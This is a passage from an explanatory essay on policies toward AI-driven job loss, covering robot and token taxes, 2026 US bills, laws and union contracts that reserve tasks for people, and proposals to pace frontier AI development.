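The first three can happen under partial automation. Freelance illustrators, for example, can lose their bargaining power before advanced AI exists. Partial automation could also give a small part of the workforce more power, even as much of the workforce loses influence. If machines do nine of the ten tasks in making a product, the few people who do the tenth can stop production, and they keep that power until a machine can do their task too.

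People in general could lose their power for good only if automation went much further. As long as a country depends on human nurses, electricians and lorry drivers, they can bring it to a halt by striking. Rulers who want to ignore them also need soldiers and police who will obey, and revolutions have often succeeded because the soldiers refused. Machines would have to take over all of this work, and much of it is physical, so it may be among the last to be automated.

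## Taxes on automation

Governments already influence how much work companies automate by taxing wages and machines differently. Some politicians and economists want to change that balance with a *robot tax*, meaning any tax that makes it more expensive to replace workers with machines or software. One version is a *token tax* on the units of text or data that AI models process.

A tax on automation can slow automation or raise money, but the two aims conflict because the tax raises money only from the automation it doesn't prevent. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that Americans are debating which tax to adopt before settling what it should achieve.

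### How a tax can decide who does a task

Suppose a hotel needs an hour of bookkeeping. A bookkeeper will do it if she takes home $20, and a machine costs $21 before tax. Without taxes, the hotel would hire the bookkeeper. But in 2020 Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo put the effective US tax rate at 25.5% for labour and only 5% for software and equipment. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) still gives these as the current rates. If each rate is a share of what the hotel pays, which is a simplification, the machine wins:

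| | Bookkeeper | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | $20.00 | $21.00 |
| Tax | $6.85 | $1.11 |
| What the hotel pays | $26.85 | $22.11 |

The hotel saves $4.74 an hour by buying the machine, but the government loses $5.74 an hour in tax, so the switch wastes a dollar an hour overall.

The tax rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s. Roughly half of the drop came from faster write-offs. Companies can subtract the cost of a machine from their taxable profit, and they used to spread most of that deduction over several years. In 2017 Congress let them deduct the full cost in the first year, and in 2025 it made this rule permanent.

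Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, denies that the tax code favours automation. In *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, he points out that companies have always been able to deduct wages in full, and that the old rules for machines were less generous. The new rules only bring short-lived equipment level with wages.

Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, reply with an example. Two companies each pay $500,000 over ten years, one for a machine and the other to an employee. The machine's buyer can deduct the full amount in the first year, while the employer has to spread its deductions over all ten. At the 21% corporate tax rate, each company eventually saves $105,000. But at 5% interest, the employer's savings are worth about $85,000 today, so the machine has a tax advantage of roughly $20,000.

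That advantage exists only because the buyer pays in instalments. A company that pays cash for a machine gets its deduction when it spends the money, as it does with wages, so Muresianu is right about that case. But he considers only the tax on the company's profit. Income and payroll taxes also take part of a bookkeeper's wage, while a company pays no payroll tax on software. These taxes account for much of the gap that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo found.

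### Removing the bias and going beyond it

A government could tax labour and machines equally, or it could deliberately make automation more expensive than that. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo considered an *automation tax* of 10.15%, under which a company automates a task only if doing so cuts the cost of the task by more than 10.15%. For the hotel's bookkeeping, the possible rules give these results:

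| Tax system | The machine gets the task if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| Current rates | $25.50 |
| Current rates plus the automation tax | $22.91 |
| Equal rates | $20.00 |
| Equal rates plus the automation tax | $17.97 |

Under current rates, the automation tax removes only about half of the bias, so the hotel still gives the task to the $21 machine. With equal rates, the hotel keeps the bookkeeper unless the machine really is cheaper. Adding the automation tax to equal rates would make the hotel reject a $19 machine and waste a dollar an hour to keep the bookkeeper employed.

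Removing the bias therefore makes the economy more productive. Taxing automation beyond that point has an economic cost and needs another justification, such as reducing inequality or limiting harm to towns that lose jobs.

In Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's model, the tax rates that are best for households are 18.22% on labour and 26.65% on capital, which would raise employment by 4%. Adding the automation tax to the current system would raise it by only 1.14%. No such model can be as precise as these figures imply, but its ranking of the two policies is informative. The automation tax would mainly discourage what the economists call *so-so automation*, which replaces workers without making production much cheaper. An example might be a telephone menu that replaces a receptionist without improving the service for callers.

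Cutting taxes on labour would also have been a cheaper way to create jobs than the capital tax cuts Congress chose. According to the MIT Stone Center, the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the government more than $162,000 per job. Labour tax cuts of the same total value would have cost less than $46,000 per job, partly because companies would have automated less.

### How high a robot tax should be

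Economists usually advise governments to tax incomes rather than machinery, because taxing machinery makes production less efficient. But an income tax treats a welder who earns $40,000 because robots have pushed down her pay the same as a shop assistant who has always earned $40,000. A tax on robots can raise the welder's pay by reducing the competition she faces.

Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, derive formulas for the best tax from evidence on how robots change wages. MIT's *Should we tax robots?* reports that the resulting tax is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, given current US income taxes. For an industrial robot at the average 2025 price of about $20,000, that is $200 to $740. Iván Werning said the study had "all the potential ingredients for this to be a big tax", and that they had not assumed from the start that the tax would be small.

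The best tax may even fall as automation goes further and inequality rises. It depends on how much one more robot would change wages and how much output the economy would lose without it, and even a very unequal society may gain little from discouraging it. Costinot and Werning also find that technological progress is still welcome when the government can't compensate everyone who loses from it. Their tax is a way to share the gains from that progress.

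*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion by following workers over their careers. People already in routine jobs can't easily change occupation, so it makes sense to tax robots until those workers retire. Younger people can expect automation and train for other work, so the best tax after that is zero. If the youngest of the existing routine workers were 25 when the robots arrived, the tax would last about 40 years.

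This reasoning assumes that younger people can identify work that machines won't take over. The assumption was reasonable for factory robots, but it is doubtful for general AI models that improve at many kinds of office work at once. If it fails, each generation would need protection. But a robot tax helps workers only by raising the wages of those who still compete with machines, so once machines have taken over all of a worker's tasks, paying her directly would help more than keeping the tax.

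These models also count mainly income and output, leaving out the effects of automation on families, health and communities. A company that automates doesn't pay for the harm to its town, which could justify a higher tax where jobs are concentrated. Bill Gates makes a version of this argument. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, quotes his complaint that critics ignore "the broader value of work for individuals and society".

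### What people buy and what companies use

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood want to tax the AI services that people buy for themselves, and to leave alone the machines and AI that companies use in production. Under their approach, a tourist who asks an AI model to plan her holiday would pay tax on the service, but a hotel that uses the same model for bookkeeping would not. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, apply the distinction to five common proposals:

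| Proposal | What it taxes | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services tax | Online services sold to consumers | Good |
| Token tax on consumers | AI output that people buy for themselves | Good |
| Robot services tax | Services such as delivery by robot | Good |
| Robot tax (in the narrow sense) | Owning or running robots | Harmful for now |
| Compute tax | Chips and computing power | Harmful for now |

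Taxing computing power has been compared to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. A tax on business use of AI can also tax the same tokens twice, first when a software company buys them and again when a hotel buys the software.

Economists who favour some taxes on AI are mainly concerned about revenue. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, so if AI replaced workers, the government would have less money just as more people needed support. Muresianu, a leading opponent of AI taxes, doubts this will happen, because labour's share of net income has stayed around 70% since 1940 and faster growth would bring in more tax. But like those economists, he would move taxation towards consumption.

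Korinek and Lockwood expect their advice to change if AI systems come to run companies by themselves and reinvest nearly everything they earn. There would then be few wages and little consumption or profit to tax, so governments might have to tax the resources that such systems accumulate. Korinek has an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis.

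For workers, the exemption for companies is the most important part of the plan. The hotel pays no tax on its bookkeeping software, so the bookkeeper's job is no safer than before. Revenue from the tax could pay for her unemployment benefit or retraining, but the tax would barely slow the automation of her job.

### How to collect a token tax

*Position*, the paper that compares AI-funded governments with oil states, sets out a way to collect a token tax. It works like this:

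1. An AI company bills a customer in Greece $1 for tokens. With a 10% tax, the company owes Greece 10 cents.
2. The cloud company whose computers run the model keeps its own record of use and checks it against the number of tokens that the AI company reports.
3. If the check fails, the AI company pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway has used a similar method to tax oil.
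4. If that fails too, the AI company must show auditors how the model produced its output.

Greece would get the money even if the AI company and its data centre were elsewhere, so the tax would help countries that use AI but don't make it. The tax would apply only to companies with revenue above a certain level and would exempt sales to other businesses.

The plan has practical problems. The paper rates token taxes as highly auditable but acknowledges that researchers haven't solved the problems in steps 2 and 3, so for now auditors would need access to the model's internals. A company can also avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own computers. The paper suggests an international register of advanced chips to detect this.

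Tokens are also a poor unit of measurement. Wamhoff and colleagues note that different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and that AI companies can change how they count. A tax on the bill avoids much of this problem because it depends on the price paid. But it undermines their argument for taxing tokens rather than computing operations, which is that a more efficient model does the same work with fewer operations but the same number of tokens. If efficiency also halves the price of those tokens, a 10% tax on the bill raises half as much revenue.

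### The American proposals of 2026

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists 34 possible taxes, only four of which would fall mainly on employers who automate. Most of the others would charge AI companies, data centres or investors.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 6 August. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that these rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less and rise as unemployment increases above that level. The money would create jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. According to PolicyRisk, the jobs would have to be full-time and include health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical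 leave.

Casar wants the tax to slow job losses and pay for new jobs, but at the starting rates it would do little of either. If the hotel's $21 machine is an AI service and its supplier passes on the full 3%, the service costs 63 cents more, about a ninth of the $5.74 tax gap between the machine and the bookkeeper. The rate would have to reach roughly 23% for the hotel to keep her.

A 3% tax on AI revenue would raise $3 billion for every $100 billion taxed. That would fund 40,000 jobs if each cost $75,000 a year, including health insurance. Replacing the 700,000 white-collar jobs lost since April 2023 would cost $52.5 billion a year, which would require $1.75 trillion in annual AI revenue.

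Because the tax rises with unemployment, the programme grows when more people need it, and the government doesn't have to prove that AI caused each layoff. But an ordinary recession would also raise the tax. And the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so it could stay low while many graduates never find a first job.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes taxes on digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI companies. The revenue would go into an AI Horizon Fund, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. The fund would support small businesses and paid training for work that depends on human judgement, trust or physical presence. The bill would also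 raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks.

Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, points out that the bill for Kelly's tax on AI use defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of data. Plain English text takes about six bytes a word, so a 1,600-word contract would fit into one unit, while a two-megabyte picture would fill 200, even though drafting the contract may replace far more paid work. Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not yet profitable, so the tax on excess profits could bring in little from them at first, although the large technology companies that sell them computing power are profitable.

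Gates made his proposal in an August essay that calls for taxes on AI tokens and robots. He had suggested a robot tax in 2017, and economists strongly criticized the idea. He argues that employers pay payroll tax on a worker but can usually write off a robot at once. He wants a tax to slow the shift to automation "a little" and help pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. He would exempt uses that make medicine and education cheaper, and would reserve some jobs for people.

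None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Casar's bill had gone to two House committees, and Kelly's had no co-sponsors the day after he introduced it. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Gates made his proposal in an essay rather than a bill, almost three weeks after Casar proposed a token tax.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a different, one-time tax that the largest AI companies would pay in shares. The public would own half of each company through a fund that pays dividends. Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay $1,000 per American in the first year. The tax wouldn't make AI more expensive to use, but voting shares would give the public some influence over AI companies, and that influence wouldn't depend on anyone's labour. Sanders's bill had no co-sponsors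 in September either.

Opponents of automation taxes have also drafted legislation. ALEC's *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, a model law for US states, treats a tax as discriminatory if it applies to AI but not to equivalent software.

### Objections and replies

Defining a robot is the most practical difficulty. A warehouse that installs robots and dismisses hundreds of people is an easy case, but Wamhoff and colleagues also describe a law firm that uses AI and hires fewer juniors. A tax on layoffs would miss the law firm, as well as a new company that never employed anyone, which could undercut an older rival that kept its staff. Casar's bill has a similar problem with models that anyone can download. A company using such a model pays only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, and a company that grows without hiring can deny that it reduced those costs.

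Lawmakers can avoid defining "robot" by changing general taxes. They could slow tax write-offs for all machines, or lower the payroll tax to make every worker cheaper to employ. This approach is less precise, because slower write-offs also make useful equipment more expensive.

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called Gates's 2017 proposal "protectionism against progress". Muresianu similarly asks readers to imagine a nineteenth-century tax meant to slow railways, and blames part of Japan's economic stagnation on slow adoption of software. The objection is strong against a tax that goes beyond equal treatment but weak against removing a bias, because the hotel in the example wastes money when it buys the $21 machine. Gates accepts that his tax would cause some inefficiency and thinks a society made richer by AI can tolerate it.

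AI companies might also move abroad. *Position* cites evidence that innovative firms tend to go where taxes are lower, and the Tax Foundation warns that ending full write-offs for some AI data centres, as two senators have proposed, could drive investment overseas. A tax based on the customer's location largely removes this incentive, since an AI company would owe the tax wherever it was based. But customers can also move work abroad. A hotel chain could have a foreign subsidiary do its bookkeeping and buy the tokens there.

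Small countries also face pressure. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its technology companies' digital services. *Position* therefore recommends that groups of countries act together, and cites the European Union, which passed its AI and privacy laws despite American opposition.

Finally, some machines help workers. Robert Seamans, an economist at New York University, argued in 2017 that a robot tax would reduce hiring and wage growth wherever robots and people work together. The lifting robots in Japanese nursing homes are an example, and a tax on all robots would have discouraged their use. A tax on layoffs would spare these robots but miss companies that stop hiring. A cut in payroll tax again avoids the problem, because it would make carers cheaper to employ without taxing the robots.

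### How long a tax would delay automation

A tax postpones the automation of a task until the machine's price has fallen enough to make up for it. By Kording and Marinescu's figures, the price of an AI task halves about every six months, and the price of an industrial robot about every 13 years. If prices kept falling at these rates and wages stayed the same, the delays would be:

| Tax on the machine's price | Delay for an AI task | Delay for an industrial robot |
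|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8 days | 7 months |
| 10% | 25 days | 21 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 13 years |

A modest tax could therefore give factory workers useful time. In 21 months, retirement alone could shrink an occupation by about 4%. The same tax would give an office worker less than a month. It would make no difference to tasks that AI can't yet do well enough, because price isn't what stops employers from automating them.

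This calculation assumes that AI prices keep falling very fast. If they levelled off, a tax could keep some tasks with people indefinitely, but only those for which AI was barely cheaper. Most of the proposals would mainly raise money or change who owns the gains:

| Measure | Effect on automation | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Lower payroll tax | Slows it in every kind of work | Costs money |
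| Slower write-offs for equipment | Slows purchases of machines, with only an indirect effect on rented AI | Raises money |
| Robot tax of 1% to 3.7% | Slows robots slightly | Raises a little |
| Token tax on companies | Slows AI very little at 2% or 3% | Grows with AI sales |
| Token tax on consumers only | Hardly affects paid work | Grows with consumer use |
| Tax on excess profits | Hardly any | Depends on AI companies becoming profitable |
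| Tax paid in shares | Hardly any | Depends on the value of AI companies |

Slower write-offs have little direct effect on rented AI because a hotel that pays by the token has no machine to write off. It deducts its AI bill right away, just as it deducts wages. Slower write-offs would apply to the supplier's data centres and affect the hotel only through higher token prices.

A token tax can also fall on companies and spare consumers, the reverse of what Korinek and Lockwood recommend. Tom Steyer proposed one during his 2026 campaign for governor of California. Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that it would have covered "large-scale corporate AI use", at an unspecified fraction of a cent. Such a tax at least applies to the decisions that eliminate people's jobs, but it would have to rise about as fast as the price of AI falls to keep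 people doing many office tasks.

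## Laws, contracts and pacing agreements that keep tasks with people

A tax stops protecting a task once machines get cheap enough, but a ban works at any price. If a law said that only a person could do a hotel's bookkeeping, the hotel would have to hire one even if software cost a dollar a year. Limits of this kind can act on the task itself, on the employer who assigns it or on the developer whose future models might take it over:

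| Where the limit acts | Example | Who enforces it | A common way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Only a licensed person may give therapy | A licensing office | Sell the service under another name |
| The employer | A port may not use fully automated cranes | The union | Send the cargo through another port |
| The developer | A new model may not help build its successor for 60 days | A regulator, or the developer itself | Do the research in another country |

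### Tasks that only a person may do

Illinois has reserved therapy for people since August 2025. Licensed therapists may use AI to help with scheduling, billing and notes, but AI may not counsel a client or decide on treatment by itself. The state's licensing department can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. The law doesn't stop anyone from confiding in a general chatbot, and it exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so a company can sell much the same conversation as "wellness". A therapist could also approve an AI's treatment plan after a glance, which would be hard for an inspector to detect.

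Rules that require a human driver are easier to check, because an inspector can see whether anyone is in the cab. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person in heavy driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed both. Vivian Dong, then a Harvard law student, described two proposals to ban self-driving cars in a survey from about 2017. India's top transport official said the government would ban them to protect jobs, and a lobby for professional drivers asked New York for a 50-year ban. Keeping a driver in the cab preserves the driver's wage but can leave the driver with little to do except watch the road.

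Bill Gates wants governments to consider such limits across the whole economy. Gates (2026) suggested a "Human Reserved" domain of work that society leaves to people even if machines could do it, in *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, the August essay that also called for robot and token taxes. ThePrint reports that he argues replacing some workers would cause severe economic disruption, and that some jobs have a human quality that technology should not replace.

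According to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates would permanently reserve some work for people, and he mentioned childcare and jury service as work that suits them better. He would protect other jobs temporarily, such as those of factory workers too near retirement to change careers. In education and health care, he would protect the professions but let their members use AI.

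Gates told Axios that in "a very extreme form" of the idea, he could imagine initially reserving 40% of jobs for people, but no more than that. He has not settled who would choose the jobs or how to catch companies that cheat. Cheating would be easiest in office work, because a report written by AI and signed by an analyst looks like any other report, whereas an inspector can see whether a person is looking after a child.

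### New Jersey's petrol pumps

New Jersey has barred drivers from pumping their own gas since 1949. The official reason was fire risk, but the usual local account is that established station owners wanted the ban because a rival in Hackensack had opened self-service pumps and was undercutting them. Oregon had a similar law but allowed self-service statewide in 2023, so New Jersey is now the only state with a complete ban.

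Self-service shifts the attendant's task to the customer, so it isn't strictly automation. But the attendant loses her job either way, and few other tasks reserved for people have such a long record.

Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, used US census records from 1977 to 1992 and found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump. On that estimate, New Jersey's ban on self-service preserves about two jobs at a station with eight attendants. The station would still need the other six without the ban, because somebody has to take payments and mind the shop.

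Economists who have studied the bans in New Jersey and Oregon generally estimate that they raise prices by a few cents a gallon. New Jersey drivers may not have noticed, because a low fuel tax kept the state's petrol cheaper than its neighbours' for decades. Suppose the ban adds 4 cents. A driver who buys 500 gallons a year pays an extra $20. A station that sells 1.2 million gallons collects an extra $48,000, or $24,000 for each of the two jobs preserved. That is less than the cost per job of the tax cuts on capital or labour that the MIT Stone Center compared, though drivers pay it rather than the government. This result depends heavily on the sales figure, which is invented.

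New Jersey's ban on self-service gas has lasted partly because people like it. In a 2022 Rutgers poll, 73% of the state's residents said they preferred to have an attendant fill the tank. The ban is also hard to avoid, because few drivers will go to Pennsylvania to save 60 cents on a 15-gallon tank, and stations can't move the work abroad.

### Union contracts

Unions can reserve tasks for people without any new law. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Its members approved a contract in February 2025 that runs until September 2030. The contract bars equipment that works without any human involvement, and employers must agree on staffing with the union to introduce partly automated machines. If a port breaks these terms, the union can take it to arbitration. The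 contract covers the whole coast, so a shipping company can't avoid it by switching from New York to Savannah, although it could use a port in Canada or Mexico.

In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union gave up its control over tasks while that control still had bargaining value. It let employers mechanise the ports, and in return they paid $29 million over five and a half years towards early retirement and guaranteed pay.

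American screenwriters won limits on AI in 2023 after a strike of 148 days. Under their contract, AI output doesn't count as writing, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios must tell writers if any material they give them is AI-generated. They can't force writers to use AI, but a writer may use it if the studio agrees. Writers therefore largely decide whether to use AI in their own work, but the contract doesn't require studios to commission as many scripts as before. It ran only until 1 May 2026, after which the limits depended on what the union could win in the next negotiation.

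Union contracts cover few people. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and bookkeepers and event planners rarely do.

### Dismissals and layoff notices

In China, the limits come from ordinary employment law. An employer may dismiss a worker if a "major change in objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, a company had used AI to replace a worker who collected map data by hand. Arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business decision and didn't qualify as such a change. In 2026, a court in Hangzhou ruled for a quality supervisor whose employer had turned to AI, offered a different post at 40% less pay and then dismissed the supervisor for refusing it. Such rulings guide other Chinese courts but don't generally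 bind them.

An unlawfully dismissed worker can ask for the job back but usually gets money, at double the lawful severance pay of one month's wages for each year of service. Someone who earned 15,000 yuan a month for six years would get 180,000 yuan instead of 90,000. If the AI costs very little, the employer recovers the extra 90,000 yuan after six months of not paying that worker's wages. The rule therefore discourages hasty replacement but won't save many jobs in the long run. An employer can also avoid the penalty by not hiring anyone when a worker leaves.

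American law mostly requires employers to give notice of layoffs. Since 1988, employers with at least 100 workers have generally had to announce plant closures and mass layoffs 60 days ahead, or pay workers for the missing days. In 2025 New York began asking employers on its notice form whether automation was a cause, and hardly any said yes in the first year. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed in November 2025 that large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter. Companies would still decide which layoffs to attribute to AI, so the figures could be as doubtful as existing layoff announcements.

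Sixty days' notice is more than twice as long as the estimated delay from a 10% token tax on an office task. But employers don't have to give notice when they stop hiring, which seems to account for most of the white-collar decline.

### Slowing the developers

The third group of limits would slow the arrival of AI that can do more tasks. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace" that research. The signatories didn't promise to slow their own work, so the letter contains nothing to enforce.

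In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He had dismissed earlier calls for a pause because he thought models were too weak to reveal the dangers that mattered, so the extra time would have been of little use. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Job losses play only a small part in his argument, though he lists "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI.

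In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks of each frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine the model. The government can block its release, its internal use or even its training.
3. Outside evaluators get roughly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do.
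4. A "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
5. A further rule limits how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit could be a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter on the AI industry, says in *AI* (Parekh, 2026) that for the fifth principle, Amodei prefers blocking models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards to capping the computing power used for research. Parekh compares the result to a licence to train.

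Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of 14 days, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. He supposes that AI would reach a critical level after six more generations of Claude. Waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add about a year to a year and a half. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

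A waiting period is also easy to weaken through definitions. If it applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could avoid it by releasing several small improvements instead of a large one. Amodei argues that voluntary measures aren't enough, since one defecting company could put the public at risk. Congress would have to pass a law, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes one policy scholar who expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation and another who thinks Republicans may now cooperate.

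### Why pacing leaves today's models at work

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period applies only to using a new model for research on improving future models. During that time, the model could still do a hotel's bookkeeping if Anthropic chose to sell it. Even a complete halt to training would leave companies free to use every existing model.

A one-year delay would still make a large difference to tasks that AI can't yet do. At the pace Mertens and colleagues estimated, new models a year from now would do 22-hour text tasks about as reliably as today's models do one-hour tasks, and the delay would postpone that whole increase.

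Employers have used only part of what existing models can do, so automation could continue for years after a halt as companies reorganised their work. Better software around the same models would also let them do more, as it did in the tests on freelance projects. People could also keep using models they had already downloaded, since nobody can recall those.

Pacing therefore does little for an illustrator who is losing commissions now, but it helps an event planner more because she still has time before a model can manage her clients as well as her spreadsheets.

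### Policies that cushion the loss

Other policies help people who lose work without reserving any tasks for people. Dong draws the same distinction and concludes that both kinds will probably be needed if the risks of automation are real. Many of the bills in Congress would create training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

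In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, released a bill to expand unemployment insurance. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now. The U.S. Senate's draft text, *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would also require every state to offer at least 26 weeks. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the bill would pay "transition wages" to people who retrain after losing work to AI, and an allowance to jobseekers not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance, such as gig workers.

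The 8.5% threshold may suit a recession better than gradual automation. In a labour force of about 170 million, a rise in unemployment from 4% to 8.5% would put more than seven million extra people out of work. The fall of 700,000 in white-collar jobs since April 2023 would account for less than half a percentage point, even if everyone affected were still looking for work. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that very large displacement would also require other policies.

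One part of Wyden's bill could keep some people in their jobs, although the machine still does the task. That part covers *short-time compensation*, under which an employer cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some of them, and the state makes up part of the lost pay.

Unions have supported policies of this kind. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) quotes the president of the Teamsters, a union that represents many lorry drivers, praising Kelly's fund for training and benefits. However, the fund wouldn't stop anyone from buying a driverless lorry.

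### When a limit sends the work abroad

Whether a country can limit automation on its own depends on whether the work can move abroad. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to limit the automation of bookkeeping. Automated bookkeeping would save each country's companies $6 billion a year. Keeping the bookkeepers employed is worth $8 billion a year to each country, including the benefit to their families and towns. If only one country sets a limit, its companies send their books abroad, its bookkeepers lose their work anyway, and foreign suppliers keep half of the $6 billion saving.

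Now suppose that the same figures apply to taxi driving, except that nobody can import a taxi ride. The annual gains, in billions of dollars, are:

| Country A | Country B | Bookkeeping: A gains | Bookkeeping: B gains | Taxis: A gains | Taxis: B gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Limits | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Limits | Allows | 3 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Allows | Limits | 9 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Allows | Allows | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

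In bookkeeping, each country does better by allowing automation, whatever the other does, so both end up with $6 billion when they could have had $8 billion. With taxis, a country that sets a limit gets $8 billion whatever its neighbour does. But if keeping people in the work were worth only $4 billion, a limit would be a mistake in either industry, even if both countries agreed to it.

Translation, programming and animation can be moved abroad, while nursing, childcare, jury service and filling petrol tanks must be done locally. The way a law is written also matters, because it can cover services supplied from elsewhere. Illinois regulates therapy offered to people in Illinois, so a company can't avoid the law by putting its computers in Ireland. A country could likewise require a human signature on all accounts filed by its own companies. This would protect bookkeeping work for those companies,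 but not the work bookkeepers do for foreign clients.

Limits on automating tasks that can't be moved abroad can still hurt exporters. If haulage makes up 5% of the cost of exported furniture, and a rule requiring human drivers makes haulage 40% more expensive, the furniture costs 2% more to produce.

Two countries can also keep to an agreement if each can see what the other does. In the bookkeeping example, a country that cheats gains $1 billion in the first year but loses $2 billion in every later year if the other country then drops its own limit. This threat is weaker when the agreement concerns frontier AI, because a country that cheats might gain a lead that nobody can reverse. Cheating is also harder to see, which is one reason Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies.

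*Pacing the Frontier* also says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to Stanton, Amodei wants to change the incentives by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off China's remote access to data centres, and protecting American models from theft and copying. If China can't catch up quickly, the United States loses less by slowing down. But these controls may make China less willing to join an agreement.

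### What limits cost

Reserving tasks for people makes services more expensive, which hurts poor people most. *‘Humans Only’* (Sunny K S, 2026) describes India's problem as protecting livelihoods while keeping essential services affordable. If the law bans artificial therapists, a patient who can't pay for a human one may get no therapy at all. Defenders of the Illinois law can reply that poor treatment can be worse than none, and that a low price is no benefit until somebody has shown that the service works. That argument justifies a ban only until somebody has shown this. Someone who thinks therapy ought to be done by humans would keep the ban regardless, but should then help pay for patients who can't afford treatment.

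The loss could be enormous if governments reserved as much work as Gates imagines. Korinek and Suh's formulas, with nine machines per worker and the same simplifications as before, give:

| Share of tasks reserved for people | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None, and machines can do everything | 10 | 1 |
| 40% | 5 | 4 |

Reserving 40% of tasks quadruples the wage but halves output. Even with unlimited machines, output could not exceed 6.25 times its original level, because people would still do the reserved tasks at their old speed. A society that could be trusted to share its income would do better to automate everything and divide the output of 10. Reserving tasks makes more sense if workers doubt that the owners of machines would keep paying them, or if they value the work itself. The model assumes that machines give no help with reserved tasks, so a rule that allowed such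 help would reduce output by less.

Limits on automation can also protect people who don't need protection. Licensed therapists gain from a law against AI therapists, just as New Jersey's established gas station owners gained when the state banned cheaper self-service stations. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by giving each limit an end date, after which its supporters would have to justify it again. They could also compensate workers for accepting automation, as West Coast ports did in 1960, and let customers have the cheaper service.

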